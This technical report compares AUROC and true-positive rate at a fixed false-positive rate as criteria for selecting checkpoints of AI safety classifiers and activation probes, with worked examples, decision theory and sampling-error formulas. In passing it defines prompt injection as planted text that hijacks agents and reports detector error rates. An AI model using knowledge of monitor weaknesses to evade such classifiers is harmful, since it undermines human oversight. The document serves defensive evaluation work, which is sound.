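# Choosing a safety classifier checkpoint by true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate or by AUROC

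## Checkpoints, thresholds and the two measures

A safety classifier is a model that screens the traffic between people and an AI system. It takes in a prompt, or a prompt with its reply, and returns a numerical score. A higher score means that the text looks more like the harmful examples from training. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores at or above it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. A classifier that needs little compute scores every exchange while the model is still writing its reply. If it flags the exchange, a larger classifier checks it, and if that one flags it too, the system refuses. Other operators send flagged items to a human reviewer.

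Training usually produces more than one candidate classifier. A training run passes over its data many times, and the developer can save the model after each pass, called an epoch. Each saved state is a checkpoint. Retraining from another random seed, which changes the model's initial weights, produces a new series of checkpoints, as does changing the hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure such as its learning rate. Many recent safety classifiers are activation probes, small classifiers whose input is the internal activations of the language model they guard. For these, the developer must also choose which of the model's layers to use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) chose the layer for one such probe by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, scoring the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth has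 been scored. This report calls all of these candidates checkpoints, because the developer has to choose one of them to deploy, whether they differ by epoch, seed, hyperparameters or layer.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained 100 seeds of each of their probe designs at Google DeepMind and kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with taking the median seed, this lowered the error on test data by 0.008 on average. That gain is modest compared with the difference between designs, since the median seed had an error of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for a plain linear probe. They advise developers to work on the design before the seeds. But they also found that the best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had picked. Some of that gap is luck, because the best of 100 seeds on any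 one dataset tends to look better than it is, but a better selection method could have captured the rest.

Developers rank checkpoints by a selection criterion, a number computed on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. Two criteria are widely used. One is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful items a checkpoint catches when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of harmless ones, say 1%. The other is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items across all thresholds.

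### Which checkpoint, which threshold, which result

Between training and deployment, a developer decides which checkpoint to keep, where to set its threshold, and what result to report on a test set, which is data not used in the first two decisions. People often conflate these decisions because the same statistics can be used for all three.

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) chose the checkpoint and the threshold separately. They trained a model for 20 epochs to detect unsafe conversations and mark the passages responsible. They kept the eighth epoch because it had the best average precision (a ranking measure related to AUROC) at marking those passages, which was their main purpose. A different epoch may well have been the better detector. They then used validation data to choose the detection threshold that caught the most unsafe conversations while flagging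 at most 5% of the harmless ones, and kept that threshold fixed for the test set. The classifier flagged 5.5% of harmless conversations in the test set as a whole, and 8.6% of those from the harder of its two sources, although they had set the threshold on the same kind of conversation. The realised false-positive rate on other data can therefore differ a good deal from the target rate used to set the threshold.

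Kramár and colleagues used one formula, a weighted average of error rates, to set the threshold on validation data, to rank the seeds, and to compute the result they reported on separate test data. Using the same formula for all three is fine as long as the data stay separate. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors of prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in an email or web page to hijack an AI agent. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless items that went into its reported result, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since anyone deploying one would have to fix the threshold in advance.

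Developers choose a checkpoint before setting the final threshold. They can compare checkpoints by AUROC without setting any threshold, but comparing them by true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate requires a provisional threshold for each one. They can still set the final threshold later on fresh harmless data.

### Both measures by hand

At a given threshold, a classifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags. Together, the two rates make up its operating point. As the threshold drops from above the highest score to below the lowest, both rates rise from 0 to 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR over this range of thresholds. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a classifier that scores at random, whose curve follows the diagonal,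 and 1 for a perfect classifier, whose curve goes straight up the left edge.

Suppose two checkpoints score the same fifteen validation items, five harmful and ten harmless:

| | Scores of harmful items | Scores of harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.96, 0.91, 0.87, 0.82, 0.08 | 0.75, 0.62, 0.50, 0.45, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.18, 0.11, 0.04 |

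At a fixed FPR of 10%, ten harmless items allow one false flag. Only the harmless scores determine the threshold. Checkpoint A's second-highest harmless score is 0.70, so its threshold goes just above that. Three of the five harmful items, at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.88, score above the threshold, so A's TPR at 10% FPR is 60%. For checkpoint B, the threshold goes just above 0.62 and four harmful items score above it, so its TPR is 80%. In general, with n harmless items and a target FPR of α, the threshold goes just above the harmless score that ranks k + 1 from the top, where k is αn rounded down.

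AUROC needs more counting. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half, so it is enough to go through all the pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the harmful item scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Five harmful and ten harmless items make 50 pairs. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the harmful item scores higher, with a tie counting as half. In checkpoint A, the harmful items at 0.97 and 0.93 score above all ten harmless items, and the one at 0.88 scores above nine. The one at 0.55 scores above seven and ties with another, for 7.5, and the one at 0.35 scores above six. The total is 42.5 out of 50, an AUROC of 0.85. In checkpoint B, four harmful items score above all ten harmless items and the fifth scores above only one, so the total is 41 out of 50, an AUROC of 0.82.

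The two criteria favor different checkpoints, since B catches more harmful items at the chosen FPR but A has the higher AUROC. A's advantage comes from its lowest-scoring harmful item, which outranks six harmless items, while B's outranks only one. To catch that item, an operator would have to lower A's threshold to 0.35, and A would then flag four in ten harmless items.

### Conventions that change the number

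The details of the calculation hardly matter on a large dataset, but on a small one they can change the result by more than the difference between two checkpoints.

A harmful and a harmless item tie at 0.55, so when A's threshold drops to that score, both become flagged together and the ROC curve moves diagonally instead of up or across. The area under that diagonal stretch equals what the half-credit rule gives. Counting the tie as a win would make A's AUROC 0.86, and counting it as a loss would make it 0.84. Ties also affect how many items a threshold flags. The usual Python routine, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc_curve*, counts an item as flagged when its score is at or above the threshold, while Tehabsim and colleagues flag only scores strictly above it. At a threshold of 0.55, checkpoint A flags three harmless items under the first rule and two under the second. Such ties are rare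 with finely graded scores but constantly arise when a classifier gives whole-number ratings or when rounding puts many scores at 1.00.

A less obvious choice is where to put the threshold between two neighbouring harmless scores. In checkpoint A, every threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.90 flags exactly one harmless item. The TPR is 60% just above 0.70 but 40% at 0.90, because the higher threshold misses the harmful item at 0.88. Both figures are a TPR at 10% FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores, the value that a share α of them exceed, and flag only what lies strictly above it, which gives the higher figure in this example. The code published with *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) uses the upper end of the gap instead. The paper tested a classifier that tells toxins from harmless proteins, as part of a project on screening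 gene-editing plans made with AI. On a subset with 100 harmless proteins, the code put the threshold at the highest harmless score, which produces one false flag and so an FPR of 1%. The classifier caught 63% of the toxins there, the same share as with no false flags, because lowering the threshold to the top harmless score flags that protein and, barring ties, no additional toxins. A threshold just above the next harmless score would still have produced only one false flag and might have caught more toxins.

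Most target FPRs can't be hit exactly, because with n harmless items the FPR moves in steps of 1/n. Ali and colleagues' full test set held 362 harmless proteins, and 1% of 362 is 3.62. The FPR nearest to 1% comes from flagging four of them (1.105%), and the classifier then catches 71.99% of the toxins. Keeping the FPR to at most 1% means flagging three (0.829%), and the classifier then catches 70.95%. The difference of five toxins out of 482 matters little here, but two checkpoints can easily differ by less. If the operator means the target as a cap, "at most" is the right rule.

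Interpolation avoids the steps by drawing a straight line between the attainable points. For checkpoint A at 25% FPR, the "at most" rule gives two false flags and a TPR of 60%. The next point on the curve is at 30% FPR and 80% TPR, so interpolation gives a TPR of 70%, or three and a half harmful items out of five. No single threshold achieves that. An operator could reach it on average by tossing a coin to choose between the two thresholds, but that would be a strange way to run a safety system. By default, scikit-learn's routine leaves out points of the curve that lie on a straight line between their neighbours. This does not affect the area, but a program that takes the last listed point under the cap can miss an attainable threshold on a sloped section of the curve.

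Which of these conventions a developer adopts matters less than applying the same one to every candidate.

### Why false positives have a cap

Nearly everything a safety classifier screens is harmless. If a service handles a million exchanges a day, an FPR of 1% means roughly 10,000 false positives daily, each of which blocks a legitimate request or takes up a reviewer's time. When harmful requests are rare enough, false positives outnumber correct flags. The problem is worse for agents, because one task involves many separate checks. Liu ran the detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as paying a bill or searching a calendar. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of these outputs at its default threshold, including a message that read "Password updated." Since a single flag is enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

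Developers account for the harm of false positives in their procedures. Kramár and colleagues used a formula that weights the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. It gives less weight to errors on hard negatives than to missed attacks. Hard negatives are harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about a famous data breach. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared probes at a fixed refusal rate. The probes used different layers and training objectives, and each one's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then measured how many attacks got through. Since almost all of WildChat is harmless, this is in effect a comparison by TPR at fixed FPR. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

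An operator with a cap on FPR wants the checkpoint that will catch the most harmful items in live traffic with its threshold set to keep live FPR within the cap. The operator can't measure this when choosing a checkpoint. TPR at fixed FPR on the validation set estimates it directly, but from very few items. If the harmless item that checkpoint A scored at 0.70 had instead scored 0.89, A's TPR at 10% FPR would have dropped from 60% to 40%, while its AUROC would have dropped only from 0.85 to 0.83. AUROC is steadier here because it uses every pair of harmful and harmless items, though most of those pairs don't affect performance near the operator's threshold. The choice of criterion therefore depends on which is more likely, for a given validation set and target FPR, to pick the checkpoint that performs best in use.

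## Decision theory: why judge a classifier where it will be used

A deployed classifier runs at one threshold, and what the operator gains or loses depends on the TPR and FPR there. The rest of the ROC curve describes thresholds nobody is using. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, starts from what the operator wants at that one operating point and works back to the choice of checkpoint. The operator can set a limit on false positives or assign a weight to each kind of error. Either way, it is natural to compare checkpoints at an operating point. This reasoning doesn't lead directly to AUROC, though the case for AUROC is better than that might suggest.

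### Detection under a cap

The version with a limit goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked it out for statistical tests in the 1930s. Among all classifiers f whose FPR is at most α, pick the one with the highest TPR:

maximise TPR(f) subject to FPR(f) ≤ α

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best flagging rule when the distributions of harmful and harmless items are known exactly. Let h₁(x) be the probability density of an item x among harmful items and h₀(x) its density among harmless ones. The rule flags x whenever h₁(x)/h₀(x) exceeds a threshold λ, chosen so that it flags exactly a share α of harmless items. The ratio is the gain in true-positive rate per unit of false-positive rate from flagging items like x, so flagging the items with the highest ratios first catches the largest share of harmful items within the cap α.

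Nobody knows these densities for text, so developers train classifiers and compare them on samples. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) extended the theory to this situation. A companion paper, *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* (Scott, 2005), gave two reasons to prefer capping the FPR to minimising total error or cost. In fields such as network intrusion detection, people find it easier to name a tolerable FPR than to put a cost on each error. The formulation also doesn't use the prevalence of harmful items, which training data seldom reflects. Both reasons apply to safety classifiers.

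Scott then asked how to compare two trained classifiers when all one has is an estimated FPR and TPR for each. Rejecting any classifier whose estimated FPR is above the cap seems the obvious rule, but it is a bad one. The FPR comes from a sample, so a classifier whose true FPR is right at the cap will land above it much of the time by chance. Many practitioners would also accept a slight excess in return for a large gain in detection. Scott proposed this score instead, where lower is better:

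E = (1/α) × max(FPR − α, 0) + (1 − TPR)

The first term is a penalty for exceeding the cap, in proportion to the relative excess. The second is the share of harmful items missed. Subramanian and colleagues trained a classifier with a target FPR of 5% and a realised FPR of 5.5%, a tenth over the cap. Under this score, that excess adds 0.10, as much as missing another tenth of the harmful items.

The factor 1/α makes the penalty large enough that exceeding the cap never gives a net gain. The best attainable ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as FPR rises, so its slope at α is no greater than its average slope from the origin to that point. TPR is at most 1, so this average is at most 1/α. Each unit of FPR beyond the cap therefore adds at most 1/α units of TPR, and the penalty subtracts at least that much.

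If a developer sets each checkpoint's threshold to meet the cap on the same validation data, the first term is zero for every checkpoint, so ranking by Scott's score is the same as ranking by TPR at fixed FPR. The penalty can affect the ranking when the threshold was set on other data, as it is for a test set.

### Pricing the two errors

An operator who can put a cost on each error doesn't need a cap. Let π be the prevalence, the share of items that are harmful. The expected cost per item is

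cost = π × (1 − TPR) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × FPR × (cost of a false positive)

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, used this formula to draw lines of equal cost on the ROC plot. Two operating points cost the same if the line through them has slope

m = [(1 − π) × cost of a false positive] ÷ [π × cost of a miss]

Lines further up and to the left have lower expected loss. Sliding a line of slope m down from the top left corner until it touches one of the curves finds the best checkpoint and threshold together. In one of their examples, negative items outnumber positive ones by five to one. If the two errors are equally bad, the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and a different classifier can be the best choice.

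Harmful items are far rarer than that in the traffic of an AI service, so the lines are steep unless a miss is vastly worse than a false positive. If one item in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, m is about 10. Steep lines touch a curve near its left edge, where FPR is low. The formula that Kramár and colleagues used gives the FPR a tenfold weight, which also makes m equal to 10 if we ignore the formula's term for hard negatives.

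Provost and Fawcett also considered a team that can handle only K cases. An operator who sends flagged items to human reviewers faces the same limit: flagged items, harmful and harmless together, can't exceed K. When almost all traffic is harmless, the harmful items take up little of that capacity, so the limit is nearly the same as a cap on FPR.

### What AUROC averages

Write TPR(t) for the TPR that a checkpoint reaches at an FPR of t. The area under the curve is then

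AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(t) dt

which is the plain average of the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Since TPR is never more than 1, everything that happens below 1% FPR contributes at most 0.01 to AUROC. The stretch below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001, while the stretch from 50% to 100%, where the classifier would be blocking most legitimate requests, contributes up to 0.5. In the extreme, a checkpoint can have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing at all at 1% FPR. This happens if the top 1% of harmless items outscore every harmful item and every harmful item outscores the rest.

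Both criteria are special cases of ∫ TPR(t) w(t) dt, where w(t) is the weight given to each FPR and the weights add up to 1. AUROC spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 100%, while TPR at fixed FPR puts all of it on the target FPR. If w represents the operator's beliefs about which FPR the classifier will run at, the criterion is the share of harmful items the operator should expect to catch. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) reports that antivirus experts tolerate an FPR of around one in 10,000 or less. AUROC gives that whole range a total weight of one in 10,000.

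### Two checkpoints whose curves cross

A simple model shows how much the two criteria can disagree. Suppose two new checkpoints, again called A and B, both give harmless items normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful items are also normally distributed, with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 under A, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 under B. B therefore gives harmful items higher scores on average, but those scores vary more.

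Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores. An FPR of t requires a threshold of z = Φ⁻¹(1 − t), the same for both checkpoints. The share of harmful items above it is

TPR(t) = Φ((μ − z)/σ)

For AUROC, draw one harmful and one harmless item. The difference between their scores is normal with mean μ and variance 1 + σ², so the probability that the harmful item scores higher is

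AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

This gives Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.961 for A and Φ(3/√5) = 0.910 for B. By the usual standards that is a clear win for A. At 1% FPR the threshold is 2.326, and the TPR is Φ(0.174) = 0.57 for A and Φ(0.337) = 0.63 for B. Other FPRs work the same way:

| FPR | Threshold | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 2.3% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
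| 5% | 1.64 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The ROC curves cross where 2.5 − z = (3 − z)/2, which is at z = 2 and an FPR of 2.3%. An operator who capped the FPR at 0.1% and chose by AUROC would catch about 280 of every 1,000 harmful items, instead of the 480 the other checkpoint would catch.

The area between the two curves is only 0.0016 to the left of the crossing and about 0.053 to the right. A's lead in AUROC comes from thresholds that an operator with a 1% cap would never use. Much of that lead comes from harmful items that B scores very low. B scores 6.7% of harmful items below the median harmless item, compared with 0.6% for A. With a 1% cap, the operator misses all of those items whichever checkpoint is running.

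Weighting the errors by their severity also favours B over a wide range of weights. With m = 10, the quantity to minimise is (1 − TPR) + 10 × FPR. A does best at an FPR of 1.5%, where it catches 63% of harmful items and the total is 0.52. B does best at an FPR of 0.7%, where it catches 61% and the total is 0.46. A has the lower total only when m is below about 4.75. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, this means that a miss is worse than about 2,100 false positives. An operator might well hold that view for a classifier that guards against mass-casualty weapons, and should then run A at an FPR of 3% or more, which means refusing at least 3% of harmless requests.

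### The case for AUROC

If one checkpoint's ROC curve lies above the other's at every FPR, that checkpoint has both the higher TPR at any target FPR and the higher AUROC, so either criterion would select it given unlimited data. AUROC is less noisy on a small validation set, so selecting by AUROC may well yield the better checkpoint more often.

How common this is depends on what counts as crossing. Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, write the curve for normally distributed scores as TPR(t) = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(t)), where in this example a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ. Any two such curves with different values of b cross exactly once, at the FPR where

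Φ⁻¹(t) = (a₁ − a₂)/(b₂ − b₁)

For A and B the right-hand side is −2, so the curves cross at an FPR of 2.3%. If B's harmful scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 2, the curves would cross at an FPR of 99.4%, and B would be better at every practical FPR. B would also have a higher AUROC than A, at 0.978. So whether two curves cross matters much less than whether they cross between the target FPR and the range of FPRs that contributes most of the area.

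Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that ROC curves should often cross in practice, because developers tend to compare classifiers of similar quality and similar curves seldom dominate one another. Hand cites an earlier comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, in which one classifier dominated the others on only one dataset. Checkpoints from the same training run are probably even more alike than those classifiers. But when two curves almost coincide, picking the worse checkpoint makes little difference.

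AUROC also needs no threshold, which helps when the target FPR is unknown. A developer may have to choose a checkpoint before anyone has decided how many refusals users will put up with, or several products with different caps may share one classifier. Škvára and colleagues call this the typical defence of AUROC, but reply that AUROC summarises all operating conditions, most of which are very different from the ones of interest. An operator who doesn't know whether the cap will be 0.1% or 1% still knows that it won't be 40%, and should prefer B in either case. Drummond and Holte's *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes Adams and Hand's earlier argument that a summary over all possible costs is "worthless" if the actual costs are known to put the threshold on one side of the crossing.

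Provost and Fawcett deal with an uncertain target differently, by delaying the choice. The convex hull of the curves is the shape a string would make if stretched tight over the top of them all. Only checkpoints that touch the hull can be the best choice for some combination of prevalence and how much each kind of error matters. A developer can keep just those checkpoints and pick one when the target is known. Both A and B touch the hull, so the developer would keep both and switch between them if the cap moved past the crossing. Storing a few extra checkpoints takes very little space, especially when they are activation probes, but the developer would have to test each replacement before it goes live.

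Scott mentions in passing that numerous studies had found that maximising AUROC works better than minimising the error rate, even when the goal is a low error rate. This may be the best argument for AUROC. If it is right, the measure one cares about isn't always the best one to select by, since a criterion that uses more of the data can make up for measuring something slightly different. Scott still held that AUROC is not a relevant measure for classifiers designed to operate near a certain point of the ROC plot. The two positions are compatible because the studies concerned error rate, while a classifier whose false-positive rate is capped at 0.1% operates in a much smaller part of the curve.

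### Hand's charge and the reply

Hand's main objection to AUROC is that it compares classifiers by different standards, like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and comparing the numbers. This objection is more fundamental than the one about crossing curves.

The argument begins with the link between costs and thresholds. If the operator knows the cost of a miss and of a false positive, there is a best threshold. It lies at the score where the probability that an item is harmful equals

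(cost of a false positive) ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

Above that score, flagging is worth the risk of a false positive. If the operator doesn't know the costs, it makes sense to assign weights to the plausible cost ratios, calculate the loss at the best threshold for each, and take the weighted average. Hand showed that for one particular choice of weights, this average loss is a constant times 1 − AUROC. Those weights are the distribution of the classifier's own scores over all items, harmful and harmless together, so a classifier with different scores gets different weights on the cost ratios. But the weights shouldn't depend on the checkpoint, because how bad a miss is compared with a false positive is a fact about the problem.

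Hand gives an example of two ROC curves that both have an area of 0.75. The weight AUROC implicitly gives to the two errors being equally serious is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other. Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. On a small set of bank customers' records, AUROC and the H measure ranked two models in opposite orders. The first model had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H value of 0.038, while the second had an AUROC of 0.591 and an H value of 0.035.

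Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the charge depends on assuming that the operator always finds the best threshold. In practice, the threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on new data, and some users never look for it. So they dropped the assumption. Suppose that someone picks an item at random and uses its score as the threshold, while the cost ratio is equally likely to be anything and has no connection with the threshold. They proved that the expected loss is then

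2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2

AUROC is the only term here that depends on the classifier, and neither the choice of item nor the spread of costs favours one classifier over another. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the loss ranges from 1/4 for a perfect ranking to 3/4 for a completely reversed one. A perfect ranking still incurs a loss because a randomly placed threshold usually misclassifies some items. Flach and colleagues add that nobody disputes AUROC's coherence as a measure of ranking, and that Hand's choice of a fixed cost distribution is arbitrary.

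Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …?*, concede that AUROC is coherent when a limit on the share of items flagged determines the threshold, as in medical screening with a fixed number of follow-up appointments. But they find its weighting unsuitable because it treats flagging hardly anyone and flagging almost everyone as equally likely. If the share is known in advance, they recommend measures based on counts at the threshold that share determines.

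Hand's objection to AUROC still holds for an operator who weighs misses against false positives. When the operator sets thresholds well, AUROC can't serve as an average over one set of weights common to all classifiers. The objection also applies to TPR at a fixed FPR. The slope of a checkpoint's ROC curve at its operating point is the gain in TPR per unit increase in FPR. At 1% FPR, that slope is 14.7 for A and 7.1 for B. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, 1% FPR is the best operating point for A when a miss is about 680 times as bad as a false positive, and for B when a miss is about 1,400 times as bad. No operator holds both views at once. Hand makes the general point that, except in special cases, one can fix the distribution of FPRs or the distribution of weights across classifiers, but not both.

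Hand prefers to fix the relative cost of the two kinds of error, because he sees it as a feature of the problem and the FPR as a choice. For many safety classifiers, the reverse seems closer to the truth. An outside limit on refusals or reviewers' hours caps the FPR, while hardly anyone can say how many false positives are as bad as one missed request for weapons advice. An operator in that position can compare checkpoints at the same FPR without inconsistency, because the cap, not the relative cost, determines the threshold. An operator who does know the relative cost should compare checkpoints by expected cost and let each have its own FPR.

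The reply by Flach and colleagues also correctly describes when AUROC measures performance in use, which is when thresholds are set at the scores of randomly chosen items. If nearly all traffic is harmless, such a threshold gives an FPR below 1% about one time in a hundred. An operator who set thresholds this way would do well to choose by AUROC, but no operator of a safety classifier would do so. For these operators, how AUROC weights thresholds is a stronger objection to it than its incoherence.

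### Partial AUC

There is a measure between the two. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed it for comparing medical tests when the whole range of FPRs is not of interest, and illustrated it with CT scans of the head. The partial AUC is the area under the curve between two chosen FPRs, t₀ and t₁:

pAUC(t₀, t₁) = ∫ TPR(t) dt, taken from t₀ to t₁

Dodd and Pepe argue for the partial AUC using the example of population screening, where most people are healthy and false alarms are expensive, so only low FPRs are practical. They point out that the full AUC includes FPRs at which nobody would operate. They also show that the partial AUC divided by the width of the interval, t₁ − t₀, is the probability that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless item from the matching slice of the harmless scores. For the interval from 0 to 1%, that slice is the highest-scoring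 1% of harmless items. The divided partial AUC is also the average TPR over the interval.

The raw area is awkward to read. Even a perfect checkpoint has a partial AUC of only 0.01 between 0 and 1% FPR. Škvára and colleagues divide by the width of the interval, which brings a perfect score back to 1. McClish's standardised form also corrects for chance. The documentation of MedCalc, a statistics program, gives it as

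standardised pAUC = ½ × [1 + (pAUC − min)/(max − min)]

Here max is the area for a perfect classifier, t₁ − t₀, and min is the area for one that scores at random, ½(t₁ + t₀)(t₁ − t₀). The result is 0.5 for a random classifier and 1 for a perfect one, as with AUROC. For A and B, numerical integration gives these values:

| FPR interval | Average TPR, A | Average TPR, B | Standardised pAUC, A | Standardised pAUC, B |
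|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 0 to 5% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| 0 to 10% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Partial AUC ranks B above A when the interval is short and A above B when it is long, with the switch occurring when the upper end is a little above 6%. Scott objected that the endpoints are somewhat subjective, and in this example they determine which classifier ranks higher. Dodd and Pepe say that the choice of endpoints should depend on the costs and benefits of each outcome, and admit that this is complex.

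Partial AUC from 0 up to the cap averages in the stricter caps, which suits an operator who expects to tighten the cap later. It can lead an operator who stays at the cap to choose the worse classifier. With a cap of 5%, this partial AUC is higher for B because B is better at stricter caps, but at 5% itself A catches 80% of harmful items and B catches only 75%. An operator who expects to stay near the target would do better with an interval around it, such as 0.5% to 2% for a target of 1%. This keeps the comparison close to the operating point while using more of the harmless scores than a single threshold does, which should make it less noisy than TPR at fixed FPR.

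Škvára and colleagues define another compromise, which covers the whole curve but weights each FPR by 1/FPR. The ranges from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100% then count equally. This is reasonable when you don't know which order of magnitude the FPR cap will have. The weighting needs a lower limit on FPR, because the weights grow without bound as FPR approaches zero. The smallest nonzero FPR on a validation set is one divided by the number of harmless items, so the weighting depends partly on the size of the dataset.

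## Sampling theory: how small validation sets mislead each criterion

The previous section used exact ROC curves for checkpoints A and B. A developer only has estimates from a validation set, and another set of the same size would have given different estimates. With 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, measured TPR and measured AUROC are both noisy enough to put two checkpoints in the wrong order, though not equally often.

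### The error in a measured true-positive rate

A measured TPR at a fixed FPR can be wrong because the harmful items in the validation set happen to be easier or harder than usual, or because the threshold is in the wrong place.

Let n₁ be the number of harmful items, n₀ the number of harmless ones, and α the target FPR. If the developer knew exactly where the threshold should go, the share of harmful items above it would vary between validation sets like the share of heads in n₁ tosses of a biased coin, with variance TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁. In practice the threshold comes from the harmless scores, so its true FPR is α + e instead of α. By the same coin-tossing argument, the error e has a variance of about α(1 − α)/n₀. If the ROC curve has slope s at α, an error of e in FPR moves the TPR by about s × e, which adds s² times the variance of e. The harmful and harmless items are separate samples, so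 the variances add:

variance of measured TPR ≈ TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + s² × α(1 − α)/n₀

*Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves* (Koopmeiners and Feng, 2011) states this result for medical tests and builds on a 1996 proof by Hsieh and Turnbull. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (Li and Yu, 2026) derives the same expression for randomised experiments, where it is an upper bound on the variance.

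TPR is hard to estimate at low FPRs because the ROC curve is steep there. The threshold sits among the few highest harmless scores but often where harmful scores are dense, so a small shift in the threshold hardly changes the FPR but changes the TPR a lot. Checkpoint A's curve has a slope of 14.7 at 1% FPR. With 1,000 harmless items, one extra harmless item above the threshold moves the threshold up one place in the ranking of harmless scores, which lowers A's measured TPR by about 1.5 points. At 0.1% FPR the slope is about 100, and one extra item lowers the measured TPR by about 10 points.

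The formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items:

| Checkpoint and FPR | True TPR | Slope | Error from harmful items | Error from threshold | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.1% | 28% | 100 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| A at 1% | 57% | 14.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| A at 5% | 80% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| A at 10% | 89% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
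| B at 1% | 63% | 7.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Error in the threshold contributes little to the variance at 10% FPR but accounts for about nine tenths of it at 0.1%.

The figures for 0.1% are rough because the formula assumes that the curve is nearly straight over the range where the threshold might fall, and that range is wide when a single harmless item sets the threshold. The slope for a real checkpoint is also unknown. Li and Yu estimate it from the measured curve on either side of the target, over a distance proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. For 1,200 items and a constant of 1, that is nearly 3 percentage points each way, which would extend below zero for a target of 1%. Li and Yu call this estimate unsuitable for the extreme tail and replace it with one designed for very low FPRs, but even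 that needs a good number of both harmful and harmless items above the threshold.

### The error in a measured AUROC

A set of 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items contains 200,000 pairs, and AUROC uses all of them. They are far from 200,000 independent pieces of evidence, since each harmful item appears in 1,000 pairs and an unusually difficult one drags them all down. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed how to allow for this. Write θ for AUROC, Q₁ for the probability that two random harmful items both outscore one random harmless item, and Q₂ for the probability that one harmful item outscores two harmless ones. Without ties,

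variance of measured AUROC = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)

*An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) proves the exact version with ties, which subtracts a quarter of the probability of a tie inside the bracket.

For checkpoint A, Q₁ − θ² and Q₂ − θ² are both about 0.0070, and the standard error is 0.0065. For B, the standard error is 0.0146, more than twice as large, because B's harmful scores are so spread out that its measured AUROC depends on how many very low scores the set happens to include. The harmless items contribute little in either case. Moving one harmless item from below every harmful score to above them all lowers AUROC by 1/1,000.

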